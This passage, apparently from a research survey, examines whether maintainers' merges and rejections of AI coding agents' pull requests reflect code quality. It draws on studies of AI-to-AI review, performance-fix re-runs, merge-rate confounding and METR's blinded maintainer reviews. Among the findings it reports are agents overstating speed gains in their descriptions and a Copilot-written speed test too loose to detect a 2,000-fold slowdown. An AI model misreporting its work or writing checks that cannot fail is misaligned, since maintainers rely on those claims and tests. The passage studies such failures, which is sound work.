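A maintainer may approve a patch mainly because an AI reviewer found nothing wrong with it. AI review of agents' work is already common. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 248,641 pull requests from agents that received at least one AI review. In 208,145 of them, the same product, usually Copilot, wrote and reviewed the code. The first AI review typically arrived within minutes. The data can't show whether a person also reviewed the request, or how much weight the maintainer gave to the AI's opinion.

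If the maintainer simply follows an AI reviewer's verdict, the check depends entirely on that reviewer, which adds little if it misses the same mistakes as the model that wrote the patch. A capable model will already have corrected many of the mistakes it can recognise, so those left in a finished patch are disproportionately ones it can't. A second copy of the model is likely to overlook many of them too.

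Suppose 10 of every 100 patches contain a serious fault. A reviewer that passes all the good patches and catches 60 percent of the faulty ones lets 4 faulty ones through, so 90 of the 94 approved patches, or 96 percent, are good. Now suppose the reviewer, like the author, cannot see 8 of the 10 faults, and catches 60 percent of the other 2. About 9 faulty patches get through, and 91 percent of approved patches are good, up from 90 percent before review.

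Choosing a different model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Two AI reviewers can agree because the patch is right or because both are wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that you can't tell which from their agreement alone.

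Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether review by a different model catches more errors, using 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 caught 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7 percent. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come as much from using a stronger reviewer as from using a different one. The study is also small, and the planted errors may not be the kind that Opus 4.6 would make and overlook.

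A different reviewer can also do harm. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, then had each model review and rewrite both models' solutions without running them.

| Model that wrote the solution | Correct without review | After review by Claude | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
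| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed its own solutions, it repaired 3 and broke 3. GPT-5.5's solutions improved when it reviewed them itself, and improved more when Claude reviewed them. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it repaired 3 and broke 13. Newer models may do better, but the reviewer's ability will still matter as well as its independence. For a maintainer, AI review is most useful as a list of things to check.

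### A test for independent acceptance

Four questions can establish whether a particular merge was independent acceptance:

| Question | Data needed | Problem with public records |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone other than the author, or the person who ran the agent, make the decision? | The people behind the opening and merging accounts, and who gave the agent its task | One person may appear as two accounts |
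| Did the contributor need that person's consent? | Merge permissions at the time, and the project's rules on approval | GitHub hides some permissions |
| Was the decider free of any stake in the agent's success? | Employer, owner of the repository, and any payment | People can keep their memberships private |
| Did the decider examine the change personally? | Comments on particular lines, requested changes, or the decider's own account of the checks | A silent reading leaves no trace, and a short approval may only repeat an AI's |

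A merge passes if the answer to all four questions is yes. If researchers can't answer a question from the data, they should record the merge as "unknown" and not assume that an outsider approved it. For the second question, the contributor's merge history is a useful partial substitute for missing permissions data. A contributor who had already merged work into that repository probably didn't need anyone's consent, but this check will miss people who have permission and have never used it.

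To calculate an acceptance rate, a study also needs the requests that outside maintainers rejected or ignored, selected by the same rules. When maintainers merge a request without comment, researchers could ask a random sample of them what they checked, preferably within a few days. Better records would make much of this unnecessary. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose that coding tools publish which products and model versions wrote and reviewed each change, what triggered the review, and how people were involved.

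## What merges and rejections reveal about the code

An outside maintainer can misjudge a change even after reading it carefully. To find out how often this happens, researchers need a way to check the code that doesn't depend on the maintainer's decision. They can do this with performance fixes, because the contributor claims that a program will run faster or use less memory, and anyone can test that claim by running the old and new versions. *Merged, Not Measured* made this comparison for agents' fixes that projects had merged and, separately, for fixes they had rejected.

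The study started from the 71,677 agent pull requests in the newest curated AIDev subset. A text filter picked out 7,660 whose descriptions resembled performance fixes. Two language models labelled each of these and a third settled their disagreements, which left 1,613. Researchers coded those by hand, two working independently and a third resolving disputes, and confirmed 1,262 performance fixes in 582 repositories. Of these, 625 had merged, 480 had closed without a merge, and 157 were still open, so 57 percent of those no longer open had been accepted.

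### Merged fixes that did not deliver

The researchers re-ran 30 of the 216 merged fixes that changed at least one test file, favouring code they could build and run in isolation. For each fix, they measured the same operation before and after the change at three workload sizes, running each version 12 times at each size. A fix passed if it lowered the measurement at the largest size by at least 5 percent, the reduction was unlikely to be due to chance, and it reached any figure claimed in its description.

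| Result at the largest workload | Merged fixes |
|---|---|
| Delivered the improvement | 18 |
| Improved, but by less than the description claimed | 3 |
| No significant gain | 6 |
| Got worse | 3 |

Only ten of the 30 descriptions gave a number, and the measurements reached it in four cases.

Some fixes also changed what the program did. The researchers generated extra tests for the changed lines and ran them on the old and new versions. In 14 of the 30 fixes, the new code behaved differently in a way the description didn't mention. In ten of those, it failed or gave a different result on inputs the function was meant to handle. For example, a faster search in java-util, a Java library, missed keys inserted in descending order, and the project had to repair it later. A rate limiter, meant to hold back clients that send too many requests, let a blocked client through when more than 1,024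 clients were active.

Judged on speed alone, 12 of the 30 merges were false acceptances, where the project accepted work that was wrong or didn't do what it claimed. The tests that came with the fixes gave maintainers little help, because in 17 of the 28 cases where they could run on the old code, they passed there too and so couldn't show any improvement. Elsewhere in the dataset, Copilot added a speed test to the build tool rsbuild that allowed 100 milliseconds for an operation that took the old code about 41 microseconds, so the operation could become 2,000 times slower and still pass.

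Some of the faults were visible to anyone who read the code. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library that displays audio, merged a Codex fix four minutes after opening it. The fix was supposed to save frequency data so that the program wouldn't recompute it when a user zoomed. But the new code decided whether to reuse the data by checking a field that it never set, so the program still recomputed the data each time it drew decoded audio.

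The re-runs show that false acceptance happens in real projects, and that a merge is poor evidence for a performance claim unless somebody measured the performance. They don't give a general rate of false acceptance for agents' code, because the sample is small, non-random and weighted towards small fixes whose gains easily disappear. Claims about speed are also harder to check by reading than ordinary bug fixes.

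### Rejected fixes that worked

The study sampled 30 rejected fixes whose descriptions reported a measurement, and 23 of them could run. An AI agent that didn't know the outcomes ran each version three times. The researchers counted a claim as holding if the measured gain was at least half the claimed gain. Six claims held, 4 held partly, and 13 failed. Six of the failures made the program slower, and one database query took 80 times as long as before. In another case, the code did not contain the improvement that the description explained.

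The six fixes whose claims held are possible false rejections, where a project turns down good work. One of them cut the number of times a chart redrew itself by a factor of 37. But of the ten fixes whose speed claims held fully or partly, two broke something else. With one of these, a tool that helps AI systems operate web browsers found only 1,334 of the 2,000 interactive elements on a test page. A maintainer may also have had good reasons to refuse a fix that worked perfectly.

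The study warns against concluding that maintainers can tell good fixes from bad because 18 of 30 merged fixes succeeded and only 6 of 23 rejected ones did. It selected the two groups differently, measured the merged fixes far more thoroughly, and used different standards for success. For 16 of the 23 rejected fixes, the agent also had to invent the workload. The figures therefore can't give the two rates that Bayes' rule needs, which are how often maintainers accept good work and how often they accept bad work. To estimate those, researchers would have to take a random sample of submissions, test them all in the same way, and only then look at which ones the projects had accepted.

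There is also little sign that testing led maintainers to reject the fixes. Nobody stated a reason in 61 percent of the 480 rejections, and a reviewer asked for a measurement in only 3 percent. Asking could be very effective, though. When Copilot proposed a cache for a set of graphics add-ons for the game Skyrim, a reviewer asked how much it would save in practice. Copilot replied that the gains were much smaller than it had first described, and the pull request was closed four hours after it opened.

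### What distinguishes merged fixes from rejected ones

Most of the properties the researchers coded did not predict whether a project accepted a fix. Projects accepted 55 percent of fixes that changed tests and 58 percent of those that didn't. The type of inefficiency made no detectable difference, and neither did attaching a measurement once the analysis accounted for the agent and the repository.

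One property of the code did matter, the share of changed lines that were deletions. It was 26 percent in a typical merged fix and 15 percent in a typical rejected one, and the difference remained within individual agents and within individual repositories. Maintainers seem to prefer fixes that rewrite existing code to fixes that add new code they would have to maintain. This preference was clear in projects that had merged between 40 and 91 percent of earlier agent requests, but the study found no sign of it in projects that had merged fewer. A project that bans AI-written code, for instance, will reject a fix whatever its quality, so decisions are probably most informative about the code when a project judges agents' work case by case.

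A blind comparison also suggests that maintainers' decisions depend on the code. The researchers gave a language model 40 pairs of fixes with the outcomes removed. Each pair had one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository. The model picked the merged fix in 33 pairs, often because the rejected one added more complexity or was harder to read. This is fairly good evidence that the merged code was better in ways a careful reader could see. However, some merged fixes may have improved during review, and the outcomes were public, so they may have been in the model's training data.

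The project's history with agents predicted the outcome better than anything the researchers measured in the code. The section on acceptance as evidence gave the gradient by a project's general record with agents. Acceptance also rose with the particular agent's record in the repository:

| Earlier requests from the same agent | Fixes accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Some, but the project had merged none | 31% |
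| 1 to 4 merged | 51% |
| 5 to 19 merged | 58% |
| 20 or more merged | 70% |

Maintainers may reasonably learn to trust an agent that has done good work for them. But leniency or easier tasks may explain part of the pattern, as with a project's general record. When an agent submits under a developer's own account, its record also partly reflects that developer's habit of merging their own requests.

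### The same deletion, submitted twice

A case from crewAI, an open-source framework for building AI agents, comes close to a natural experiment. Devin opened a pull request that deleted two lines of code. According to the description, those lines caused tool results to appear twice in the text sent to the language model. Two minutes later, a maintainer's account posted a review written by AI agents. Nobody approved the request, and Devin closed it for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer opened a request that deleted the same two lines. Another contributor approved it within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

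Since both requests made the same deletion, the first outcome can't have been a sound judgment of the code and was almost certainly a false rejection. This doesn't mean that anyone in the project was prejudiced against Devin. Perhaps nobody looked at the first request, or the human developer asked a colleague for a quick approval. A person with permission can also merge their own request, whereas Devin had to wait for somebody else to do it.

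The study looked for the same pattern in crewAI and four other projects, using 1,059 agent requests, almost all from Devin, and 953 human ones from the first half of 2025.

| Step | Agent requests | Human requests |
|---|---|---|
| Another account reviewed or commented | 89% | 95% |
| Another account approved | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% |
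| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |
| Merged by someone other than the author | 39% | 35% |

Human requests were merged about twice as often as Devin's overall, but much of that gap comes from people merging their own requests without approval. Other people merged similar shares of both groups, and once another account had approved a request, it was almost equally likely to be merged whether a person or Devin wrote it. Devin's requests were still approved less often, by 18 percentage points. That could reflect worse code, less attention or less trust, and the records don't show which. The high rate of reviews and comments includes AI-written comments posted from maintainers' accounts, so it is weaker evidence of human review than it appears.

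### Why projects close agents' requests

If false rejections like the one at crewAI are common, a rejection is weak evidence about an agent's ability. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 agent pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars to find out what had happened in each. Two people classified each request using its comments, test results and commits.

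| What happened to the 353 rejected requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Clear failure by the agent, such as failed tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work | 35.7% |
| Workflow cause, such as a duplicate, a replacement or inactivity | 31.2% |
| No visible reason | 33.1% |

Some of the unexplained rejections were probably agent failures that nobody recorded. Agent failures account for 36 percent of rejections if none of the unexplained ones are counted, and 69 percent if all of them are. Even at 69 percent, nearly a third of rejections had nothing to do with bad code. Workflow causes explained 45 percent of Devin's rejections but only 17 percent of Codex's, so comparing their rejection rates would make Devin's code look worse than it was.

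Merges can also overstate an agent's ability. Peralta and colleagues found that reviewers had visibly helped with 15.4 percent of the 364 merged requests. In half of these, the reviewers gave feedback that the agent acted on, and in the other half they added their own commits. They mostly supplied missing tests, repaired automated checks or applied the project's conventions. Reviewers visibly helped with 29 of Copilot's 49 merges but only one of Codex's 167. These counts leave out anything a developer did before opening the request, which for Codex may have been most of the work.

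### Why overall merge rates mislead

Agents and people don't submit work to the same projects, so a difference in their merge rates may come from the projects. This is an example of confounding, where a third factor affects both of the things being compared. Suppose project A merges nearly everything and project B is strict, and agents mostly work in A:

| | Merged in A | Merged in B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
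| Agent requests | 81 of 90 (90%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 86% |
| Human requests | 38 of 40 (95%) | 36 of 60 (60%) | 74% |

In this invented example, agents have the higher overall rate even though both projects accept their work less often than human work.

Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, found this reversal in real data. Infrastructure as code means files that describe servers, networks and access permissions, which software then sets up automatically. They studied 349,156 pull requests to 49,241 repositories between January 2025 and May 2026. They separated "disclosed" agent work, which was visible in the pull request itself, from work submitted under an ordinary account with traces of an agent only in the commits.

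| Who did the work | Merge rate | Difference from human requests in the same repository |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 78.9% | – |
| Undisclosed agents | 87.4% | −4.0 points |
| Disclosed agents | 76.3% | −10.4 points |

The comparison within repositories also adjusts for the size of the change, the tool and the month. Undisclosed agent work had the highest merge rate because developers tended to use agents in projects that merge most requests. Repositories with undisclosed agent work merged 86.2 percent of human requests, compared with 75.6 percent in other repositories.

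It isn't clear why disclosed work does worse. Barrak and colleagues adjusted for the type of change in a smaller sample, and a gap of 8.4 points remained. Reviewers may be warier of work with an agent's name on it, but in a hand check of 60 refused agent requests, only four closures explicitly concerned the use of AI. A more ordinary explanation is that developers discard bad attempts before submitting work themselves, while an agent that opens its own requests submits its failures too. Requests with Copilot's commits merged 86.6 percent of the time when a developer submitted them and 70.3 percent when Copilot did.

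The study also tested whether agents' configurations were worse than humans'. It paired agent requests with human ones from the same repository and period, and searched both for six wasteful patterns, such as oversized servers. In 2,645 pairs, 10.4 percent of agent requests and 10.3 percent of human ones introduced at least one of these patterns. On this narrow measure, there was no difference in quality to justify a lower merge rate. However, most of the pairs involved undisclosed agents, and the estimate for disclosed agents alone was too imprecise to show whether their configurations were worse.

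Controlling for the repository may not be enough. Some agents add a co-author line to their commits, and *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Devin's requests with the line had a merge rate 33.5 percentage points higher than those without it. Within the same repositories, the gap was only 1.6 points for Devin but still 36.2 points for Copilot. Copilot's gap fell to a statistically insignificant 4.8 points only when the researchers also excluded single-commit requests, which include the drafts mentioned earlier. That comparison had just 38 requests without the line, so a moderate effect is still possible.

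### Merge rates from 2025

Most published merge rates are now mainly of historical interest because they describe agents that newer models have overtaken. One of the earliest studies, by Watanabe and colleagues, was also among the better designed. It matched 567 Claude Code pull requests from February to April 2025 with human requests by the same people in the same projects. Projects merged 83.8 percent of the Claude Code requests and 91.0 percent of the human ones. The rejections mostly had to do with context, such as the project having chosen another solution or the request being too large.

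About 55 percent of the merged Claude Code requests needed no revision, compared with 58.5 percent of the human ones. Watanabe and colleagues counted any revision after submission, including those that the developer made without being asked, so these figures can't be compared directly with the much smaller share of merges in which Peralta and colleagues saw reviewers helping. Nearly half of the revised Claude Code requests included a bug fix, so the first version often contained an error that somebody caught before the merge.

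Later studies, which used AIDev's data up to the end of July 2025, found lower rates and large differences between agents. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found that projects had merged 65.0 percent of agents' bug fixes, with 81.6 percent for Codex, 42.9 percent for Devin and 42.4 percent for Copilot. The studies covered different agents, projects and tasks, so the drop from 83.8 percent doesn't show that quality declined.

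Merge rates can vary considerably with the type of task alone. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) found that projects merged 61 percent of Copilot's documentation changes but only 38 percent of its new features. For Codex, the figures were 92 and 81 percent. An agent that mostly writes documentation could therefore have a better record than a more capable one that mostly builds features.

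Rahman and colleagues also compared acceptance with the quality of commit messages, the notes that explain each saved change. An automated classifier counted a message as good if it said both what had changed and why. Averaged over task types, 68 percent of Claude Code's messages were good and 32 percent of Codex's, yet projects accepted 66 percent of Claude Code's requests and 83 percent of Codex's. This comparison is confounded in the same way as the others. Maintainers may also reasonably care more about the code than about the message, but acceptance did not follow this measure of quality either.

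### Whether merged code lasts

A project that merges code it should have rejected can later rewrite or remove it, so what happens to code after a merge is a further test of the decision to accept it. The main studies disagree about whether agents' code does worse than human code after it is merged.

Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, found that agents' code was changed slightly more than human code after it was merged. They sampled 1,560 commits from merged pull requests for each of five agents and for humans, all from June to August 2025, and checked the code after three days, one week and three weeks. At each point, human commits were more likely to have every added line unchanged. Agents' code also had more churn, meaning developers changed or added to more of it.

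The researchers measured the survival gap with Cliff's delta, which is 0 when two groups are alike and 1 or −1 when they don't overlap. It ranged from −0.05 to −0.14, so in 100 random pairs of a human and an agent commit, the human commit would survive better in only 5 to 14 more pairs than the agent commit would. The gap in churn was larger for some agents, with values up to 0.29.

Part of this difference may have arisen before the merge. To be sure that the agent had written the code, Popescu and colleagues used the first commit with real changes in each request and measured time from it. If a reviewer asked for changes the next day, the revised lines would count as code that hadn't survived, even though review is meant to prompt such changes. Three weeks is also too short for many faults to appear.

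Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed pull requests in repositories with more than 100 stars for 90 days after they were merged. The human pull requests came from repositories that also received agents' work.

| Who wrote the request | Merged requests followed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
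| Humans | – | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from the human rate. Codex's advantage may come from better code, but its pull requests could also have been easier or have gone to different projects.

The percentages are less reliable than the comparison between human and agent requests. Kraishan looked only at the file that each request changed most, and counted a revert when a later commit message on that file described one. That commit might have undone someone else's change to the file, and the count misses bad code that a developer rewrote without mentioning a revert. These errors affect both kinds of request, though perhaps not equally.

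The finding mentioned earlier, that no agent's work needed more follow-up changes than human work, comes from the same study and needs similar caution. The study divides the follow-up commits to a single file by the number of lines changed in the whole request, so large requests will look stable even if developers keep returning to them. A typical Claude Code request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for a human one, which may help explain why Claude Code's work appeared to need far fewer follow-up commits per changed line.

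These studies and the earlier comparison of 88 ways to analyse survival give only weak support to the idea that merged agent code is less durable. The differences are mostly small and vary by agent, and the result for Devin in the earlier comparison depended on the method. Nobody has yet followed code from the 2026 models long enough to say whether the differences persist.

Code can also stay in a project with its faults unfixed, so some researchers inspect it directly. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) examines 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents in Python projects. The researchers used SonarQube, which searches code for suspicious patterns without running it, to check each project just before and just after the merge. Their figures for the five agents add up to 190 fixes, or about 16 percent, that introduced at least one new issue.

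Most of these issues concerned style and maintainability, such as repeated text or functions that were hard to follow. SonarQube also flagged 48 probable bugs. Nearly half were function calls with the wrong number of arguments, which normally crash a Python program when they run. Agents with larger requests had more issues, but the differences between agents mostly disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the amount of code changed.

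Cynthia and colleagues conclude that a successful merge is not enough to establish quality. They are right about any individual fix, and review should catch errors like a wrong argument count. But 84 percent of the fixes introduced nothing that SonarQube could detect, and the study had no human fixes or rejected agent fixes for comparison, so it can't show whether maintainers are worse at judging agents' code than humans', or whether the code they merged was better than the code they refused. The paired infrastructure requests partly answer the first question. When projects had merged both requests in a pair, 8.9 percent of the agents' requests and 8.8 percent of the humans' had introduced at least one of the wasteful patterns.

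## Maintainers' verdicts collected in controlled studies

In a live project, what happens to a pull request depends on the code, but also on who opened it, who had permission to merge it and how the project usually treats agents. Researchers can remove most of these other influences by asking maintainers whether they would merge patches that agents wrote for a benchmark or a study. The patches never enter the project's queue, so maintainers can agree to the work beforehand and be paid for it. Researchers can also hide who wrote each patch and count every attempt, including those a developer would normally have thrown away.

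### An early comparison without maintainers

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran a small study of this kind in August 2025, with its own staff as the reviewers. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real issues from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Human developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per issue. The agent couldn't see the tests the developers had written for their solutions. METR excluded several runs in which the agent found the human solution on GitHub. Of the remaining runs, 38 percent passed the tests.

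The staff then read 15 of the agent's patches, 4 of which had passed the tests, and judged that none could be merged without substantial extra work.

| Problem found | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
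| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Outside the core function, the patches that passed had about as many problems as those that failed. They were still useful, because the staff estimated that a person could fix them in 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the whole task had taken.

Four passing patches is a very small sample. Reviewers who accept 30 percent of such patches in the long run would still reject four in a row about a quarter of the time. Both projects also have unusually strict standards for tests and documentation. A bigger weakness is that no human patches went through the same review, so nobody knows how many of those the staff would have rejected.

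### Paid review with the author hidden

For a larger study, published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one from pytest, a testing tool. They were paid by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, so they were free to accept or refuse the work they reviewed.

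The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench issues whose tests people had checked to make sure they didn't reject valid fixes. The patches covered 95 issues and came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all had passed the benchmark's tests. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected without asking a maintainer. To check this shortcut, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

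Maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they were when the issues were open. For each patch, the maintainer accepted it or requested changes, gave a main reason for any refusal, and estimated the patch's progress towards being mergeable. Each maintainer saw several patches for the same issue, which could have made them stricter or more lenient over time, but METR found no sign of either.

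METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged some time earlier, perhaps years, and did not tell the maintainers where each patch came from. The maintainers knew that humans had written some of the patches, but not that those had been merged. The blinding was imperfect because a maintainer could have recognised a human patch from the project's history or guessed from a patch's style that an AI had written it. Recognising the human patches would probably have raised their acceptance rate and made the AI patches look worse by comparison.

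### Why a third of the human patches failed

The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, although the projects had once merged all of them. Most of the rejected patches seem to have needed only small changes. The maintainers rated the human patches as 90 percent of the way to being mergeable on average, and about 85 percent of them as at least 80 percent of the way. METR concludes that the final decision is partly subjective.

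The form of the question probably contributed. A maintainer who wanted one variable renamed had to accept the patch as it was or request changes, which counted as a refusal. In a live project, the same maintainer might rename it and merge the patch. The projects' standards may also have changed since the original merges. Even so, these reviewers look somewhat more consistent than the NeurIPS committees described earlier, though code and papers are too different for a close comparison.

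METR divides the maintainers' acceptance rates for AI patches by 68 percent, the rate at which they accepted human patches. Suppose the maintainers accept 34 of 100 AI patches. If all 100 had been as good as the human patches, they would have accepted about 68, so the adjusted score is 34/68, or 50 percent. The benchmark's own scores need no adjustment because every human patch passes its tests.

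This calculation assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. In the earlier formula, *a*, the acceptance rate for good work, is 68 percent and *b*, the rate for bad work, is zero. If the maintainers also accepted 10 percent of bad patches, 34 acceptances would mean that about 41 of the 100 patches were good, not 50.

The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from just 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 80 percent. A raw score of 34 percent would become 62 percent with the lowest baseline in that range and 43 percent with the highest. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The adjustment is still much better than none, because without it readers would blame the agents for rejections that human work would also have received.

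### The gap between the tests and the maintainers

After METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

| Project | Maintainers | Adjusted gap |
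|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 2 | 18.3 points |
| Sphinx | 1 | 23.3 points |
| pytest | 1 | 43.1 points |

The gap appears in all three projects, so one harsh reviewer probably didn't cause it, but its size is less certain. Pytest may have higher standards than the other projects, or its only reviewer may have been strict, and the data can't distinguish these explanations. The scikit-learn maintainers divided the patches between them, so the study didn't measure how often two maintainers would disagree about the same patch. The standard error reflects only variation between patches, and a different group of four maintainers could have produced a noticeably different gap.

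METR repeated the analysis with an easier standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80 percent of the way to being mergeable. The agents' scores were still only about half of their test scores, so fussiness over details doesn't explain the gap either.

Maintainers rejected some patches over style or the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the issue at all. The reasons varied by model. Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the newer model also produced more patches that passed the tests and failed at their main task. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 issues, compared with 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. Poor code quality was the only fault in many of its additional passing patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved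 mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

The difference looks larger when METR expresses it as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' verdicts. Most tasks in the benchmark fall within a narrow range of lengths, so these figures depend on extrapolation and are rougher than the gap in acceptance rates.

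There is only weak evidence that the gap between benchmark scores and maintainers' acceptance rates is growing. If it were, benchmark scores would overstate progress as well as ability. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference is not significant by the usual threshold. When METR kept only the models that led the field when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose faster than the test score.

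### What one attempt can show

Each agent had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas the human patches were finished work that had already been reviewed. METR therefore warns against reading the study as a fair comparison between people and AI, or as evidence that agents can't meet maintainers' standards. Better instructions and a round of feedback might fix many of the quality problems. Developers in live projects often ask an agent to revise its work, so the study is best read as a test of first drafts.

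Other choices favoured the agents. The maintainers ignored missing tests, a fault in almost every patch in the 2025 comparison, and METR removed stray debugging files before review. The old copies of the projects couldn't run their usual automated checks, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests and asked them to judge the rest by reading. This may have made the maintainers less suspicious of errors, though they also lacked a tool they would normally use.

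The models are now more than a year old, and their successors are much more capable. The newest similar evidence comes from outside open-source software. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI graded six recent models by hand on tasks from its own work. No model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Benchmarks can therefore still miss differences that matter to the people who would use the work. However, this result is only weak evidence of how many of these models' patches a maintainer would accept today.

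### Writing the maintainer's standard down

A study like METR's needs new reviews for every new model. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition (the company behind the coding agent Devin), avoids this by having maintainers specify in advance what a mergeable solution must do. Tests and language models then apply those criteria to each patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) cites METR's findings as one reason for building the benchmark.

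The first version had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are short, and the agent has to work out the rest from the project, as a human contributor would.

| Question | How the benchmark checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the change work? | Runs hidden tests, which a language model can adapt to the names the agent chose |
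| Does it build and follow the style rules? | Runs the project's own commands |
| Do the agent's tests detect the problem? | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| Does it stay within the task? | Limits which files, and how many lines, it may change |
| Is the code well written for this project? | A language model compares it with the maintainer's written criteria |

The third check would catch the uninformative tests that *Merged, Not Measured* found in many performance fixes.

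Maintainers class each criterion as a blocker, which would stop them merging, or as a lesser sign of quality. In one task, an agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning, then sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The program printed the same text, so ordinary tests would not catch the problem. But if somebody later changed where the function sends its output, the warning would be split in two. This counts as a blocker in the benchmark. The criticism is sound, though many maintainers would probably ask for a quick correction instead of refusing the work, and a benchmark with one attempt can't distinguish between those responses.

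Lu and colleagues tried to make the criteria hard to cheat. Each task's author tried to pass the criteria with a deliberately wrong solution, then looked for valid solutions that they would wrongly fail. The author also wrote four solutions of different quality to check that the scores separated them, and a Cognition researcher reviewed every task. By Cognition's own analysis, FrontierCode misclassifies 81 percent fewer solutions than leading alternatives. However, Lu and colleagues do not report the most direct check, which would be to show maintainers new patches without the scores and see whether they agreed with the benchmark.

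### FrontierCode 2.0 and its scores

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55 percent more projects than the first version and adds security patches and performance work. It has 43 percent more blocking criteria and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one part of the code and a parallel part has the same bug, the agent should find and fix both.

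In 80 percent of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the upstream project accepted. Reviewers often found cases that the upstream code had overlooked, and an automated audit found a security vulnerability in one project's version, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. The benchmark can therefore be stricter than the projects were, and a patch that fails it might well have been merged. Similarly, the maintainers in METR's study rejected human patches that their own projects had accepted.

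| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop from 1.1 to 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 points |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 points |
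| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 points |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has since reported 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, the best result in the company's comparison.

A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and the others receive a weighted score for all the criteria they meet, so these scores don't measure the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. Opus 5.5 would score 45.5 percent if half of its patches cleared every blocker and those patches averaged 91 percent, but also if 65 percent cleared them and averaged 70. Since no patch can score above 100 percent, the share that clears the blockers must be at least as high as the score. Lu and colleagues did not publish a score for human contributors on the original benchmark, so it is hard to say whether 49 percent is far below what a competent newcomer to these projects would score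 or fairly close to it.

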